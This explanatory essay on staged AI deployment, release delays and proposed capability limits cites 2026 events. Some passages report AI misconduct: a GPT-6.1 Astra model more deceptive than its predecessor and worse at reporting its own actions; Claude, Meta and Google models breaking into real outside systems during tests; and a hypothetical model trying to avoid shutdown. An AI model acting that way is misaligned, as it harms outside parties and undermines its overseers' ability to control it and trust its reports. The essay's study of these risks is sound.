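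Alexander seems to have been right about the leads. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American developers were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Open-weight models were about 4 to 7 months behind in hacking. The evidence on whether companies would slow down is more mixed, because both OpenAI and Anthropic held back models that autumn.

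### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected to OpenAI's account of it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying the company had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, as iterative deployment requires. He said none of the caution had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. Brundage worried that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to delay a model would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

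The history supports Brundage's main point, but he overstated it, since OpenAI had no public plan for the later steps when it first withheld the full model. OpenAI's account also has some truth, because the release was partly a rehearsal for more dangerous models. But rehearsing also makes sense for a danger that grows gradually, so the rehearsal does not show that anyone expected a sudden jump.

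Mowshowitz also defended OpenAI's caution. In 2019 critics had demanded the immediate publication of a model whose effects nobody knew, and OpenAI could not have recalled the weights once they were public. OpenAI could learn only afterwards that the effects were small. If developers conclude that the delay was foolish because nothing bad happened, they will probably be too slow to delay a dangerous model.

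### Small steps and long waits

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases systems often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one another.

A developer can respond by taking smaller steps between releases. OpenAI and Anthropic released many minor versions in 2026, but a minor version can still behave quite differently from the one before it. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026), it was worse in OpenAI's tests at staying within the limits of its task and at reporting what it had done, so experience with GPT-6 Astra would have given users too much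 confidence in its successor.

Small steps also conflict with long waits unless development slows down. Suppose a developer plans to reach some level of capability in four large steps and waits nine months after each, which takes three years in total. Dividing the same progress into 12 smaller steps with the same wait after each would take nine years. To finish the 12 steps in three years, the developer could wait only three months after each. A policy that satisfied both Trager and Alexander would therefore be much slower than anything OpenAI has practised.

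### Failures that allow no second attempt

MIRI's essay accepts that experiments are informative but argues that some are too dangerous to run. More intelligent species have tended to have a large advantage over less intelligent ones, and many large animals went extinct around the time humans arrived in their regions. Humanity could learn more by building machines smarter than itself and competing with them, but it might not survive to use what it learned. The essay compares OpenAI's appeals to uncertainty to old tobacco and oil company advertisements that cited gaps in the science as a reason to carry on.

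MIRI's essay also criticizes OpenAI's long-term plan to use AI to help work out how to control smarter AI. OpenAI called this approach unproven. An AI capable enough to solve the problem may already be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart those two levels are. The essay concludes that a company taking this risk should have to show that its approach is safe, instead of asking critics to show that it isn't.

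OpenAI's best reply is that iterative deployment is meant to keep everything from depending on a single attempt. Weak systems fail in ways that people can repair, and developers can learn from those failures before they build the next system. If every careful developer stopped releasing models, a less careful one might build the first dangerous system, and nobody would have had any practice with weaker ones. Theory alone has also been poor at predicting how AI develops.

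This reply works only if a weaker system shows the same fault first, in a milder form, rather than the fault first appearing in a system powerful enough to make it fatal. If a weak model tries to avoid shutdown and fails, that is a useful warning, but the fact that a weak model has never tried gives little reassurance about a model that could succeed.

Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He supports iterative deployment for current systems, with proper precautions, and thinks a developer can move faster when it keeps the weights, since it can then withdraw a model that goes wrong. But he says iterative deployment works only if developers also use it to decide when to stop. OpenAI's 2023 promise to change its plans was too vague for that. Alexander had asked for a list of the events that would trigger each commitment and what the company would then do.

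### What experts thought of staged deployment

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to judge 27 ways to reduce the risks of the largest AI models. One was staged deployment, in which the developer offers a model through an API before publishing its weights and expands access as monitoring increases confidence.

Uuk and colleagues did not include staged deployment among their eight priority measures, which they selected by how many experts thought a measure effective and how often experts chose it for a combination of ten measures. Outside scrutiny did better, with 70–91% of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreeing that reporting safety incidents would help and 62–87% agreeing that independent audits before release would.

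In their comments, several experts said that staged deployment could reveal problems early and give developers time to fix them. Others made these objections:

- Malicious users can wait for the full release before attempting anything serious.
- Some risks appear only with a large number of users, or more varied ones.
- The approach does not work for open-weight models, and is less useful if the developer will publish the weights eventually.
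- It gives some people an advantage by letting them in first.
- A stage that misses a major risk creates false confidence.

An attacker who waits out a release stage does no harm during it, and has a harder job afterwards if defenders use the time well. But the developer may take the lack of misuse as evidence that the model is safe and expand access sooner. GPT-2's first months, when little misuse was seen, were hard to interpret for the same reason.

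The problem of scale is easy to put in numbers. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs in one session out of every 100,000. If 1,000 early users each hold ten sessions, the chance that any of them encounters the fault is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 9.5\%.$$

If a fault occurs once in every 100,000 sessions, the developer will probably not see it during a small early release. If the developer then admits ten million users who each hold ten sessions, the fault will occur about 1,000 times. Discovering a fault this way is reasonable if it produces a wrong answer, but terrible if it helps somebody make a biological weapon.

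The survey also has limits. Uuk and colleagues approached 303 experts, but only a quarter took part, and about 8% of those who did worked in industry. The researchers told them to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. Few staged releases since 2019 have met those conditions.

### When a stage is worth the trouble

The value of a release stage depends on how dangerous the next step in capability is and how much the developer's other safeguards miss. If a new model is only slightly better than one already on sale, people have little to adapt to. But the same small improvement could matter a great deal near a dangerous threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a virus.

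A narrow first release is less useful when testing is good. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a narrow first release would reveal half of the flaws that testers miss. If testers find 90% of flaws, the chance of a flaw reaching the public is 1% without the narrow release and 0.5% with it. If testers find only half, those figures are 5% and 2.5%, so the narrow release reduces the risk by five times as much.

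A developer with excellent tests, strong safeguards and close monitoring might therefore reasonably skip staged release for an ordinary model. It should be more reluctant to do so near a dangerous threshold, where it has no experience to show that its tests work and a missed flaw does more harm. But staged release is only a backup. If a flaw can cause irreversible harm, finding it when only the first 20 customers have access may already be too late.

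### Harm before anyone outside has access

Limiting a model's release cannot prevent harm it does while its developer is still testing or using it. This became a practical problem in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

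Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026) and The Indian Express (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). Mills and Sabin report that Anthropic also paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

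The victims in these cases were not customers and had no say in who could use the models. A waiting list or a topic filter on the public version would not have helped them. Better isolation of the tests would have helped, and ordinary security on the victims' own machines might have too. This is one reason to keep working on adaptation even where staged release has no effect.

Toner limits her argument for adaptation buffers to misuse and excludes loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The exclusion makes sense because the buffer depends on criminals having to wait for a dangerous capability to spread. A system could escape control inside the first company to build it, which would leave no buffer.

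Developers can also use a model internally while withholding it from the public, and they increasingly use their newest models to help build the next ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

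This weakens the case for gradual change, and OpenAI's 2023 argument did not address it. If a company withholds a model for six months and uses it to speed up the development of a successor, the public has less experience when the successor arrives, which may also happen sooner, so the change is gradual only for the company. Anthropic proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how they divide their computing power. Outsiders would then at least know when the gap between internal and public models was growing.

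### Holding models back inside the company

In the autumn of 2026, developers began to apply limits before release as well as during it. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October launch after poor test results, without exposing any customer to the model. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credited the company for this and for pausing development of other models over similar concerns, but argued that no private company should make such decisions alone. The cancellation did not delay the company for long, as it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

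Anthropic went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for slowing AI development without stopping it, and announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend).

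No incident had prompted the delay, and existing models stayed on sale. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment.

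Anthropic separately paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026), the company must develop better systems for flagging harmful use before ending the pause. In June it had released Claude Fable 5 with broad blocks on dangerous subjects while it improved its classifiers, but now it would improve them before releasing any new advanced models.

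The most unusual step was an experiment, reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), in which Anthropic waits 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models. The rule does not restrict other uses, so safety researchers could work with the model during those two weeks and get a head start over the company's own capabilities teams, much as Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start over attackers.

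Amodei wants a law that sets a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The law would also require companies to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and would let the government block the training or internal use. These rules would cover the period before release, when release limits don't apply.

### How much time the delays gain

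Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of these steps in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, using a computer model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes.

| Step | What it holds back | Lifland's estimate of the time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Pretraining of one model | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
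| 14-day wait | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait | The same use, under the proposed law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay shrinks to two or three days largely because Anthropic's other research continues. When the training run starts, the researchers will have better methods than they would have had in November and can make up much of the lost time. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model and slows the process by which one model helps build the next. The estimates for both waits assume that developers observe the waits throughout the period of rapid progress, and the estimate for the longer wait also assumes that it applies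 to every small improvement from January 2027.

The training delay could still be useful despite the small number, because its stated purpose was better security and alignment. In six weeks, 100 people do more than 11 person-years of work. If that work prevents someone from stealing the weights, it protects every later restriction on the model. However, two or three days gives the rest of society almost no time to adapt.

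Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. It is about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models, so it is a significant commercial sacrifice. But outsiders have trouble checking whether the pause is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause.

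Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and opposes a full pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that controlling AI much smarter than people will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if the talks failed. No delay by a single company can be long enough if Lifland is right, though a few well-used months may matter a great deal if Amodei is.

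### Agreed limits and how to measure them

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They wanted to restrict how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Developers would need to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable (Faisal, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, 2026).

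A limit of this kind would be a form of staged release that depended on a condition instead of a timetable. It would stay in place until developers had shown that they could manage the next level, whereas GPT-2's stages ended after nine months whether or not anyone had adapted. It would also apply to every company that agreed to it, which would reduce the risk that rivals would release the same capability without restrictions, though a company outside the agreement could still do so.

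The developers would need a common measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability $p_i$ at each of $N$ places, its loss and perplexity are

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{L}.$$

A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, the same as guessing among ten equally likely options. Raising that probability to one in eight lowers the perplexity to 8. Developers could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

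Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later training in which a model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. A company could stay within the limit and keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, so the limit would push companies to do more of this training. Kaplan also thought loss was easy to game.

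Comparing companies would also be difficult, because perplexity depends on the text being predicted, and OpenAI measured it on its own code. A shared limit would need a shared test text, which developers would have to keep out of their training data.

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better measure than computing power alone, because more efficient methods seem to account for a large part of the recent acceleration. A cap on research computing would slow the search for such methods but would not stop companies from using those they had already found.
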